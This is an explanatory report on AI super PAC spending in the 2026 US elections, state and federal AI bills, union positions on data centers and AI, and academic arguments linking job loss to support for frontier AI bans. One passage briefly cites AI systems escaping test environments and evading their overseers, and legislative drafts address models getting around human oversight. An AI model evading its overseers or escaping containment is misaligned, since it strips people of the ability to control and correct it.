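Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has backing from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

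| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1m against Alex Bores | About $15m for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8m for Darline Graham (R), with an allied group | None reported | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | $0.59m for Aaron Flint (R) | None reported | Flint conceded |
| Florida 25th | $0.26m for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $0.86m for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
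| Colorado 8th | None reported | $0.6m against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | None reported | $0.27m for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

The Colorado figure comes from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), and the other figures come from Sataua. White gives a lower figure for the AI money in South Carolina, nearly $4.1 million.

Neither network has a strong record in the table. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million and beat Bores, who had co-written New York's frontier safety law, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First spent even more, and its candidate lost. In the general election, party explains the results in the table better than AI policy does. Republicans lost four of the five races, regardless of which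 network supported or opposed them, and the one who won held a seat in Nebraska.

The South Carolina race is the one in which AI money most plausibly hurt the candidate it was meant to help. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and also won. Both Democrats used data centers as an effective line of attack, with nicknames that didn't refer to layoffs.

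White's total looks worse for the AI industry than the AI results alone would. AI and cryptocurrency super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. They spent $74.7 million backing losing campaigns and $28.3 million backing winners. But more than $64 million of the losing money was cryptocurrency money spent against Brown in Ohio. Excluding that race, the two industries spent more backing winners than losers.

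Leading the Future seems to have decided before the election that its support had become a liability. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that only 5% of the direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races, and connects this to anger over data centers and jobs. Rick Claypool of the campaign-finance watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated the data centers, and AI systems whose makers say they will automate jobs and might kill everyone. Claypool lists job loss and extinction together, as voters would also have to do for job losses to build support for AI safety. But he is a professional critic of corporate money and was guessing at voters' reasons. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

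Election spending by technology companies and investors worked well in California, in races that got less attention. They spent at least $50 million on elections to the state legislature, much of it to help moderate Democrats beat more progressive, union-backed opponents. Almost all of their favored candidates won, and at least nine are going to the capitol, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026). Ada Briceño, a labor leader and former hotel worker, ran for a seat covering parts of Los Angeles and Orange counties and led her closest Democratic rival in her campaign's own polling. Interest groups then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him, most of it from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. She didn't make it past the primary.

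California's result matters because its legislature passed the law giving customers the right to reach a human. Voters there had the same reasons to dislike AI companies as voters in Ohio, and critics tried to make the spending a campaign issue. But voters choosing between two Democrats in a legislative primary know little about either, so advertising can have a large effect. The donors' motives were also mixed. Larsen also funds a super PAC that mainly supports AI regulation and that spent $977,000 helping Manny Rutinel win the Democratic nomination in Colorado's 8th district.

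AI companies and their executives gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of that money is still available. Leading the Future alone finished the midterms with just over $20 million, which it can spend when Congress takes up AI bills or in the 2028 primaries.

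### Where the bills went

The main bills did not advance in the order expected if job loss were driving AI policy. In that case, worker-protection rules should have advanced fastest, followed by frontier safety rules.

| Measure | Kind of rule | Last known stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's frontier safety law (SB 53) | Frontier safety | Signed September 2025 |
| California's "No Robo Bosses" bill (SB 7) | Worker protection | Vetoed October 2025 |
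| Warner–Hawley bill on AI layoffs | Worker protection | Introduced November 2025 |
| Sanders data center moratorium | Building limit, with conditions on jobs and safety | Introduced March 2026 |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Frontier safety, with preemption | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Frontier safety, with preemption | Under negotiation, September 2026 |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Faster building | Signed December 3, 2026 |

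### Bills about layoffs and workplace AI

In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department how many people they laid off because of AI and how many vacancies they chose not to fill because of it. The American and French data suggest that most of AI's effect on jobs comes from unfilled vacancies.

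The Warner–Hawley bill would only collect information, which employers would supply. Managers who now blame AI for cuts that had other causes could do the same on a government form, unless penalties for false reports deterred them. On November 10, 2026, a year after the bill appeared, Andrew Mamo, the campaign adviser on Mills' panel, was still describing rules on AI layoffs as a possibility. He acknowledged that it would be hard to enforce them or to identify when automation had caused a job loss.

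Hawley is the best example of a politician who connects the two causes. Weeks before the layoffs bill, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers submit their most advanced systems to a federal testing program before release. Nothing in the layoffs bill implies a need for the testing bill, though, and Hawley has campaigned against large technology companies for years, which would explain both bills.

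On September 29, 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which requires the largest frontier AI developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. Two weeks later he vetoed Senate Bill 7, which would have required employers to tell workers when software was making decisions about them and to have a person review firings and disciplinary decisions. Newsom objected that the bill was too broad and would burden businesses that used harmless tools.

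California's legislature passed both SB 53 and SB 7, but Governor Newsom signed only SB 53. That law applied to a few rich companies, one of which, Anthropic, had endorsed it, whereas SB 7 would have applied to nearly every sizable employer in the state. Newsom had vetoed a stronger frontier bill in 2024 and then asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement, and their warnings shaped SB 53. Layoffs played no visible part in it. If anything, the comparison suggests that frontier safety rules are easier to pass when they aren't attached to rules for every workplace.

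SB 7 dealt with software that manages workers, so it would not have stopped an employer from replacing anyone with a chatbot. California's later law on customer service, which Newsom signed in 2026, comes closer to limiting replacement. It was probably easier to sign because customers as well as workers wanted it and because it applied only to large companies.

### A moratorium and a permitting law

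Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, proposed the most complete combination of the three kinds of rules. Their bill would halt construction of new AI data centers until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains with workers and protect people from higher electricity bills. The safety conditions include government review of AI products before release.

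The bill is based on the political claim. Anger about electricity prices and jobs would create the pressure, and the construction industry and AI companies would have to accept safety rules before building could start again. The weakness is that most voters who dislike data centers can get what they want without the safety conditions. A town that has banned large data centers, for example, already has what it wanted. Mamo, who had heard voters' anger firsthand, thought a national ban was a bad idea because some parts of the country want the development.

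Congress went the other way four weeks after the ballot votes, when the House passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 1, 2026, with 46 Democrats voting for it. President Trump signed it two days later, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) calls it the biggest overhaul in decades of how the federal government approves energy and infrastructure projects. Climate, public health and tribal rights groups opposed the bill, according to Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026). Critics say it will speed up the construction of data centers, which need new power plants and transmission lines.

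Supporters presented the law as a response to the complaint that had done most to turn voters against data centers, which was their effect on electricity bills. The law is meant to keep new AI data centers from raising consumers' bills, according to One News Page's *Trump signs energy and infrastructure permitting reform bill at Interior Department* (2026). According to Portuondo's *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (2026), officials presented it as a way for Trump to address the cost of living and claimed that it would unlock $1.5 trillion in energy investment. Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, one of the Democrats who wrote the law, wanted it to increase renewable energy production.

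So politicians can satisfy voters who are angry about their electricity bills while building more data centers. If the protection works, it will remove one of the main reasons for local opposition without affecting what developers run inside the buildings. This is a problem for advocates who hope that anger over electricity will help pass frontier AI rules, because politicians can address that anger separately.

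The law is weaker evidence about the election than its date suggests. Senators had negotiated over permitting for years, and the members who voted in December had been elected in 2024 or earlier, because the Congress chosen in November does not meet until January 2027. The law also concerns federal approvals, while most of the November measures used local powers over land, so a town's ban can coexist with a faster federal permit.

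### Frontier safety bills and the price of preemption

The two main federal drafts on frontier safety both included preemption of state laws. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would make developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The plans would have to cover the danger that a model a company uses internally might get around human oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

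In exchange, the draft would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Trahan's office said frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states. Labor groups also objected.

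The draft's preemption would not apply to state laws on how people use or deploy AI. California's right to a human on the phone would presumably survive, since it regulates the firm that answers the call. States could still pass laws in response to layoffs and anger about poor chatbots, but for three years only the federal government could restrict how companies develop their models.

In September, John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Cruz and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) were leading Senate negotiations on a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, by Stan (2026), reports the terms that Reuters learned from aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of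 a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

If Congress passed the proposal with the blocking power intact, it would go further than California's law, which relies on disclosure. Cruz said he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, and the negotiators did not cite job loss as a reason. Incidents like the escapes from test environments for which California later sued OpenAI are also a much better argument for blocking releases than a bank's layoffs, because they show a system evading the people in charge of it.

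The Senate's timetable suggests that other complaints about AI can delay frontier rules. Cruz canceled a committee session on AI legislation planned for before the August recess because he wanted to concentrate on child safety. In September the negotiators had still not published any text. On November 10, Persily and Nick Penniman, the founder of the political reform group Issue One, were still calling for the basic elements of a frontier AI law, including testing before deployment.

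The elections may make it harder to trade state laws for federal ones. Democrats who won after attacking Republicans for blocking state AI rules would have trouble voting to override those rules. That would protect the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It could also prevent a stronger federal law, because Thune and Cruz may not accept a federal power to block AI releases unless the law also preempts state rules. Voters' distrust of AI companies could therefore help or hurt frontier safety in the next Congress, depending partly on whether the proposed federal rules are better than the state rules they would replace.

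### Europe had rules before layoffs

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates both frontier AI and the use of AI in the workplace. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It also classifies software that helps to hire, promote, dismiss or monitor workers as high-risk and sets extra requirements for those who supply and use it, including human oversight. The law does not prevent employers from replacing staff with chatbots.

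The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law intended to protect people's rights, not as a response to AI layoffs. Legislators added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The Act shows that a legislature can produce frontier rules without the pressure that Sterri and Skjelbred expect from displaced workers, but it is less clear that a legislature could strengthen those rules without that pressure. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems, including those used on workers, by up to 16 months. The frontier duties had already begun to apply that August.

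Limits on data centers also came earlier in Europe. In November 2021, Ireland's energy regulator told the grid operators to ration new connections based on the strain on the local network, and the national operator soon indicated that Dublin would get almost no new data centers for years. By 2023, data centers used 21% of the country's metered electricity. Dublin's restrictions began a year before ChatGPT's release, so AI layoffs and fear of AI cannot have caused them.

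## How trade unions have responded

Customers had complained about chatbots for years before California gave them a right to reach a person, through a bill that a union sponsored. The fifth step of the claim, in which somebody organizes the demand for rules, depends on organizations like that union. Call agents who lose their jobs in different cities have probably never met, and they are unlikely to read draft legislation. A union can have them all as members, pay staff to read bills, and threaten a strike. Sterri and Skjelbred's prediction of a freeze on AI depends on labor movements organizing workers in this way.

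But few of the Americans who are losing out to AI belong to a union. About 11% of construction workers were union members in 2025, compared with 5.9% of other private-sector workers, according to federal figures in Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). The payroll records suggest that AI has so far mainly affected young people whom employers never hired, and most of them have no workplace to organize and no vote in a union election.

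The members whom unions do have disagree about AI, because it gives some of them work and threatens the work of others.

### Electricians and nurses

Construction workers move from project to project, and their union's main service is to find them the next one. Todd Vachon, who studies labor at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that when there is no construction, they basically live on unemployment benefits until those run out. In 2026 the next project was often a data center. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that private nonresidential construction spending in June, excluding data centers, was nearly 8% lower than a year earlier. A Northern Virginia local of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) took on hundreds of new apprentices because of data centers.

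In March 2026, North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a coalition of 14 unions with more than 3 million members, announced a partnership with OpenAI to train construction workers. In April it announced a labor agreement for the Stargate campus in Michigan, a data center project of OpenAI and the software company Oracle. Google said a $10 million grant would help a union-backed program train 70% more electricians, according to Fortune (2026).

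The companies get political help in return. Construction unions speak for projects at city council meetings, where local electricians are more persuasive than out-of-state lawyers. E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* reported that labor groups from California to New Jersey were resisting cost restrictions and water standards as well as outright bans. In May the IBEW asked its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban on data center construction and for strong labor standards instead. By October a coalition of building trades unions and businesses was promoting what it called "common-sense" regulation of data centers, according to Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers*.

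Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, acknowledged the criticism that labor is allying with some of the world's richest companies but called it unrealistic, arguing that the data centers would be built anyway. That is probably true if only one union refuses to cooperate, but it's less convincing if all of them refuse, since the companies evidently value the unions' skills and political support enough to pay for them.

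Unions whose members work alongside AI see it differently. National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union, formally endorsed the bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on data centers. Its president, Jamie Brown, accused hospital executives of using untested AI to justify unsafe staffing levels and replace nurses' judgment. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) also backs the moratorium. The flight attendants' union's position is less clear. In June its president, Sara Nelson, wanted a slowdown, but the union had not formally endorsed the bill. In August, *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) listed the union among the bill's supporters.

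Two unions have argued publicly over data centers. In August, Don Slaiman, political coordinator of the Northern Virginia local of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, wrote in The New York Times that people who want to keep using streaming, online banking and chatbots should support data centers. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, answered in The Guardian in September that unions should unite against building data centers because of the technology they make possible. His union represents clerical and other office staff, whose work is among the most exposed to AI.

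Most voters in the November ballot contests seem to have objected to how data centers affect their neighbors, while Turner objects to how the computers inside them affect office workers elsewhere. Of the objections to building data centers, his is the closest to an objection to AI itself, and a town could not resolve it by making the developer pay for its own electricity.

| Union | Members' stake | Position on a data center moratorium |
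| --- | --- | --- |
| NABTU and the IBEW | They build data centers | Against |
| National Nurses United | Hospitals adopt AI for staffing and care | For |
| OPEIU | AI can do much office work | President urges unions to oppose construction |
| AAUP | Universities adopt AI for teaching | For |
| American Federation of Teachers | Schools, hospitals and public agencies adopt AI | Defers to the AFL-CIO |
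| AFL-CIO | All of these | No support for a moratorium |

The electricians have an advantage in this dispute, whoever is right, because a moratorium would take away wages they are earning now, while many office workers are being asked to campaign against a loss they only expect. Even among the roughly six union leaders who stood beside Sanders in April to support his call, only Nelson and the nurses' representative explicitly backed a slowdown.

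### What the AFL-CIO could agree on

The AFL-CIO is the largest federation of American unions, with 65 affiliates and nearly 15 million workers, so its positions have to be acceptable to both the electrical workers' union (IBEW) and the nurses. At its June 2026 convention, delegates easily passed AFL-CIO's *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), a resolution that sets out eight principles on AI, including stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, transparency, training, and a voice for workers in AI research and development. The federation also demands that employers, both public agencies and private firms, bargain over the development and deployment of AI.

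The delegates' resolution asked for data centers to be built with union labor and for technology companies to pay their share of energy and water costs. It also called for permitting reform that speeds up projects and favors union jobs, about six months before Congress passed its permitting law. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the federation's Massachusetts branch, told Axios that "we can build data centers responsibly", and she and other leaders made clear that they didn't support a moratorium (Axios, *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*, 2026). Nelson thought the resolution fell short and wanted all the unions to meet and work out how AI affects each industry.

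The AFL-CIO's leaders use much stronger language than its eight principles would suggest. Its president, Liz Shuler, called unregulated AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime", according to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's labor federation, went further at the launch of the AFL-CIO's AI initiative, calling AI an "existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". Her next remark was about companies that harm workers without accountability, rather than about loss of control. None of the eight principles would require anybody to test a frontier model or would let a government block one.

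Unions and AI safety groups have signed the same letter at least once. In spring 2026, the AFL-CIO, the Communications Workers of America, the Writers Guild of America West, and unions representing teachers and service employees signed a letter with three groups that campaign on AI safety: Encode AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute. The letter, the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), asks Congress to include strong labor protections in any federal AI law and to let states go further.

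The safety groups signed a letter supporting the unions' demands, which includes no request for frontier safety rules in return. Opposition to preemption united the two sides, as it had united the coalition that defeated the ten-year moratorium on state laws in the Senate.

### The teachers' union

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) has about 1.9 million members, including teachers, nurses and public employees. Over 18 months, it accepted money from AI companies and then, while keeping that money, called for a pause on their most dangerous work.

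In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) announced the National Academy for AI Instruction, a $23 million program to train teachers, funded by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, told members in a discussion of AI in education that "if we want it to be better, we have to engage", according to Education Week (2025). In September two New York chapter leaders complained in MORE Caucus' *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* (2025) that the academy had started with little input from teachers like them, though they agreed with her that educators should make AI serve students.

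In March 2026, OpenAI hosted *Building an AI-Ready Workforce*, a conversation between Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), and Sean McGarvey, president of North America's Building Trades Unions. In April, Weingarten stood with Senator Bernie Sanders and the leaders of the AFL-CIO and the United Auto Workers at an event where Sanders was seeking a data center moratorium, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*. A month later she told reporters, "We did not call for the moratorium." She said the AFT wanted safeguards and was deferring to the AFL-CIO, even though the American Association of University Professors, an AFT affiliate, had endorsed the moratorium bill.

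Weingarten's position on classrooms was also hardening. On May 27 she called for schools to roll back students' use of screens and restrict AI tools aimed at them. Sparks (2026) contrasted this with the previous summer, when the union had wanted a "seat at the table" with the companies. Weingarten said she was not asking for "a total ban on AI or a Chromebook bonfire", according to the AFT.

On September 8 the AFT, its New York City local and Microsoft announced a safety and privacy standard for schools, with what AFT (2026) called legally enforceable protections. On September 15 the union's president, Randi Weingarten, wrote to the Treasury secretary to ask for an investigation of the AI industry's debts and the danger they pose to her members' pensions, according to AFT (2026). She also spoke that day at the Pro-Human Assembly, a meeting in Washington. On September 20 she published a column,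 AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), which urged officials to make safety as important as innovation. She wrote that warnings of rogue AI agents dominating or even extinguishing humanity "are no longer the stuff of science fiction", a line quoted in VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*.

On December 1, Weingarten (2026) followed the warning with *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, which calls for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks, until binding and independently verified safeguards exist. It also calls for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems modify and improve themselves in ways that could outpace human oversight. These demands go well beyond California's frontier law.

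Weingarten's reasons do not fit well with the claim that job loss will lead workers to support AI safety. She mentions that the AI race shows too little regard for workers' economic security and that workers should not bear the cost of the change, but she mostly argues that AI is developing faster than anyone can control it and that people inside the companies are warning about this. Teachers have not lost jobs to chatbots in large numbers. If anything moved her toward frontier safety, it was probably the news from the AI labs.

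Critics on both left and right think the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) is compromised. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) objects that the union signed its standard with a company that funds its academy, and that Weingarten then shared a platform with former Trump strategist Steve Bannon. Vice President JD Vance accused the union of making a deal to put AI in schools. Weingarten's *Response to JD Vance’s Misinformation* (2026) says the agreement, which now covers Anthropic as well as Microsoft, only sets rules for data privacy where a school district already uses AI.

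The money has evidently not stopped her from asking OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the academy's three funders, to halt what may be their most valuable research. It could still affect how hard the union pushes for a pause. Writing a column takes little effort, and she defended the academy in the same piece that called for the pause. A better test of the money's influence will be whether the union lobbies for a pause in the next Congress or makes its support for candidates depend on one.

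The teachers' union backs a pause on frontier AI but not a pause on data centers, though the latter is milder in some ways. The AFL-CIO's politics probably explain this. A moratorium on data center construction would set the teachers directly against the electricians. A pause on dangerous models doesn't target particular construction projects, although one that lasted for years would also reduce demand for new data centers, and the building trades would notice the lost work.

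Mills Rodrigo points out that many union members' retirement savings depend partly on the share prices of AI companies. Weingarten worries that a collapse would hurt them, but the kind of pause she wants could also lower share prices.

### What unions ask for and what they have won

Most union demands concern how employers use AI and would apply to any model. Unions want employers to bargain before they introduce AI, tell workers when software is evaluating them, and keep a person responsible for important decisions. The Teamsters want the federal government to require a human safety driver in robotaxis. Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, has pressed for a 32-hour week, which would give workers a share of productivity gains and makes sense only if those gains occur.

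The Economic Policy Institute, a research group close to the unions, reports in *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 2026) that union contracts already limit surveillance and protect some workers from displacement. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) says faculty unions have put protective language in contracts and blocked deals with software vendors.

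The best-known example is the contract that Hollywood's screenwriters won in 2023 after a 148-day strike. Studios normally pay less for a rewrite than for an original script, so a studio could save money by having a chatbot write even a bad draft and hiring a writer to fix it. Under the contract, the chatbot's draft doesn't count as source material, and the studio has to pay and credit the writer as if the draft didn't exist. The studio must also tell the writer that AI produced the draft, and can't require writers to use AI.

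The clause removes most of the profit from so-so automation in screenwriting. If a writer has to rebuild an AI draft, the studio no longer saves much in writing fees, so the draft is worth using only if it helps. The clause would do far less against AI that could write scripts nobody needed to fix. The writers also had the power to stop production for five months, whereas a typical call center has neither a strong union nor a product that the public would miss.

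Other victories have been narrower. The Commonwealth Bank's union got 45 jobs back. In September 2026, California's unions urged Governor Newsom to sign new workplace protections (CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections* (2026)), a year after he vetoed their bill on automated management. The Microsoft agreement is unusual in binding a technology company directly, but it covers pupils' and teachers' data and is not a labor contract.

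None of these rules limits the development of frontier models. The screenwriters' clause applies equally to a weak chatbot and to the most capable system, and a laboratory could meet all of the AFL-CIO's workplace demands while training any model it liked. The nurses and professors address frontier models only indirectly, by supporting a moratorium that would last until Congress passed a set of laws that includes safety laws. The exceptions are the teachers' call for a pause and an earlier intervention by the actors.

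### Actors and SB 1047

In 2024 SAG-AFTRA, the union of film and television actors, urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, a frontier safety bill that California's legislature had passed. The bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to follow safety protocols and keep the ability to shut the model down, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times*. In a separate letter, more than 100 actors, directors and other Hollywood figures also urged Newsom to sign it. He vetoed the bill and later signed a weaker successor.

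The bill offered actors no protections as workers, and would not have stopped a studio from copying a performer's face or replacing extras with digital ones. The union had struck for nearly four months in 2023, partly over those issues. Less than a year later, it was backing this bill, which was about catastrophic risk. This looks like spillover from concern about AI at work to support for AI safety, and the union had the staff and contacts to act on it.

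The case fits the part of the claim about poor-quality AI less well, because actors feared convincing digital copies, and bad ones would have threatened them much less. Actors' support also wasn't enough to make SB 1047 law. On September 17, 2024, Newsom signed two laws the union wanted to protect performers from digital replicas, but twelve days later he vetoed SB 1047, the frontier safety bill.

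There are few later cases, and labor groups objected to the Obernolte–Trahan draft. Weingarten's call for a pause is the later case most like the actors' letter, but it isn't tied to any bill. According to thevergetoday (2026), a site that copies reports from The Verge, Weingarten and members of SAG-AFTRA also signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, alongside Bannon and the former national security adviser Susan Rice; signing a declaration, however, commits a union to very little.

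Construction unions could do more than the other unions. A caption in Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests that public hostility to AI puts the unions that build data centers in a good position to make demands about safety, job protection and profits. Companies need these unions' labor and their help at council meetings, so an agreement like the one in Michigan could in principle include a commitment on safety testing. But NABTU would have to use bargaining power on something its members haven't asked for, and a company could respond by hiring non-union contractors.

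### Whether bad AI gives unions a better argument

When a union defends its members' jobs, critics can say it would do so whether or not the work was needed. That criticism is weaker when AI does the work badly, because customers, patients and pupils lose as well. Unions know this. The AFL-CIO's delegates described AI as based on technologies that are "often fundamentally flawed". The public employees' union, AFSCME, listed a resolution on behalf of patients, titled "No AI in Medicare", for its *47th International Convention* (2026). Weingarten told Vance that "our kids aren't their lab rats".

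Californians' right to reach a human on the phone suggests that the argument works, since that right helped call center workers by helping their customers. Zbur's bill probably wouldn't have been so popular if the chatbots had solved people's problems.

A nurses' union that opposes an AI because it misreads charts will lose that argument once the AI reads them better than nurses do. The Quinnipiac poll on medical scans suggests that the union would keep some public support, since most Americans still wanted a human involved. That could justify keeping one nurse to check the AI, but it would not justify keeping the same number of nurses, which is what the union is trying to protect.

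If unions persuade people that AI is an overpriced fraud, those people also have less reason to believe that it could escape human control, the most distinctive concern of frontier safety. In her December statement, by contrast, Weingarten bases her argument on AI's power and grants that it could bring medical breakthroughs and scientific discoveries. No union leader has used chatbots' failures to argue for a pause on frontier AI.

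The two arguments overlap on testing. Weingarten wants frontier developers to make binding, independently verified commitments, "as we already require of AI companies that serve our schools". A company that releases an untested hospital AI system or an untested frontier model is asking the public to bear a risk it hasn't measured. A union that has fought for checks on hospital systems could reasonably ask for checks on frontier models too, and its members could agree without believing in rogue agents. Unions could therefore support rules on testing, and perhaps on blocking releases. But this argument gives them no reason to stop companies from training a more capable model that passes the tests, even though that model is the most likely to replace their members.

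## Arguments for and against joining the job-loss and AI-safety causes

Sterri and Skjelbred make the main academic case for joining the job-loss and AI-safety causes. They think workers who expect a more capable model to replace them would eventually demand a ban on building it. The philosophers they were answering have published a reply. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie think tank, is the most persistent critic of the wider idea. He thinks safety advocates would lose control of any movement they helped build.

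### From job loss to a ban

The argument rests on four premises:

1. AI replaces workers fast enough to cause widespread unemployment, or at least a well-founded expectation of it.
2. Workers blame AI and organize against it in many countries at once.
3. Their pressure makes governments ban research into more powerful AI and enforce the ban internationally.
4. The ban lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe.

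On the first premise, Sterri and Skjelbred argue that displaced workers need time to find jobs and longer to learn new skills. Some may not try to retrain, because AI could take the new job before they finish. Sterri and Skjelbred call this "anticipatory helplessness". It would worsen unemployment, but it is hard to reconcile with the second premise, since people who feel helpless seldom organize. Voter turnout fell in American counties with more robots.

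On the second premise, they expect allies outside the unions, including employers' organizations and small businesses that AI threatens to ruin. A translation agency might well join. But a small business that buys a cheap chatbot benefits from AI, and the American construction unions have already sided with the companies that build data centers.

The third premise drew most of the criticism. In *AI Survival Stories*, their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) say they know of no good example of labor unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation across a whole field. Unrest has usually only delayed automation. The nearest exception they offer is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own gasoline. They trace the law to worries about automation, but its stated reason is the danger of fire, so an economic grievance and a safety argument may have worked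 together there. However, AI developers can move abroad to escape a ban, unlike gas stations.

Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that the pressure would cross borders. If unrest in Europe produced a European ban, American and Chinese companies could carry on, and faster growth in those countries would tempt others to leave the ban. American workers have little influence over Chinese policy. AI becomes harder to remove as an economy uses it more widely, so the rapid automation that creates the anger could also make a ban impractical. Cappelen and colleagues don't know which effect is larger.

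The fourth premise is more plausible, because Sterri and Skjelbred count temporary moratoria as bans, and a pause of even a few years could give researchers time to make AI systems safer. They concede that a ban enforced by labor could also stall that research if workers came to see all AI research as a step toward replacing them. Such a ban could also miss some dangerous systems, because unions would want to freeze AI at the point where it threatens jobs, and a system that threatens few jobs could still be dangerous if it is good at hacking or biology.

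### How fast is fast enough

The speed of displacement matters more to this argument than the total number of jobs lost. Suppose AI eliminated 24 million American jobs, about 15% of the total. Over three years, that would add 8 million layoffs a year to the roughly 20 million that American employers make in an ordinary year, an increase of 40%. Over 15 years, it would add 1.6 million a year, or 8%, which a mild recession could hide. Sterri and Skjelbred expect workers to mobilize in the first case but not in the second.

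Their argument therefore counts against the idea that mediocre, patchy automation is enough to build political support for AI safety. AI that is barely worth buying spreads unevenly, to call centers one year and translators another, and experienced staff often keep their jobs. Anyone who cites their paper for that idea has to show that displacement will speed up.

Leicht thinks much less displacement could be enough. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an interview from before the 2026 midterms, he said the public had limited sympathy for steelworkers in their late fifties who lost their jobs, but many people have children who hope for an office career. If firms stopped hiring graduates, parents across the country would notice. He also expected the midterms to be fairly quiet on AI and politicians to act in 2027, after seeing the results. So far voters have punished data centers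 more than layoffs. That doesn't refute him, but Sterri and Skjelbred's account fits the slow fall in young people's hiring at least as well.

### Accidents as an alternative

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne proposed using accidents because they worry that ordinary safety work can backfire: if engineers prevent every small failure, the public will stay complacent and never support a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that a useful accident has to be alarming enough to make governments act but not so grave that acting is pointless.

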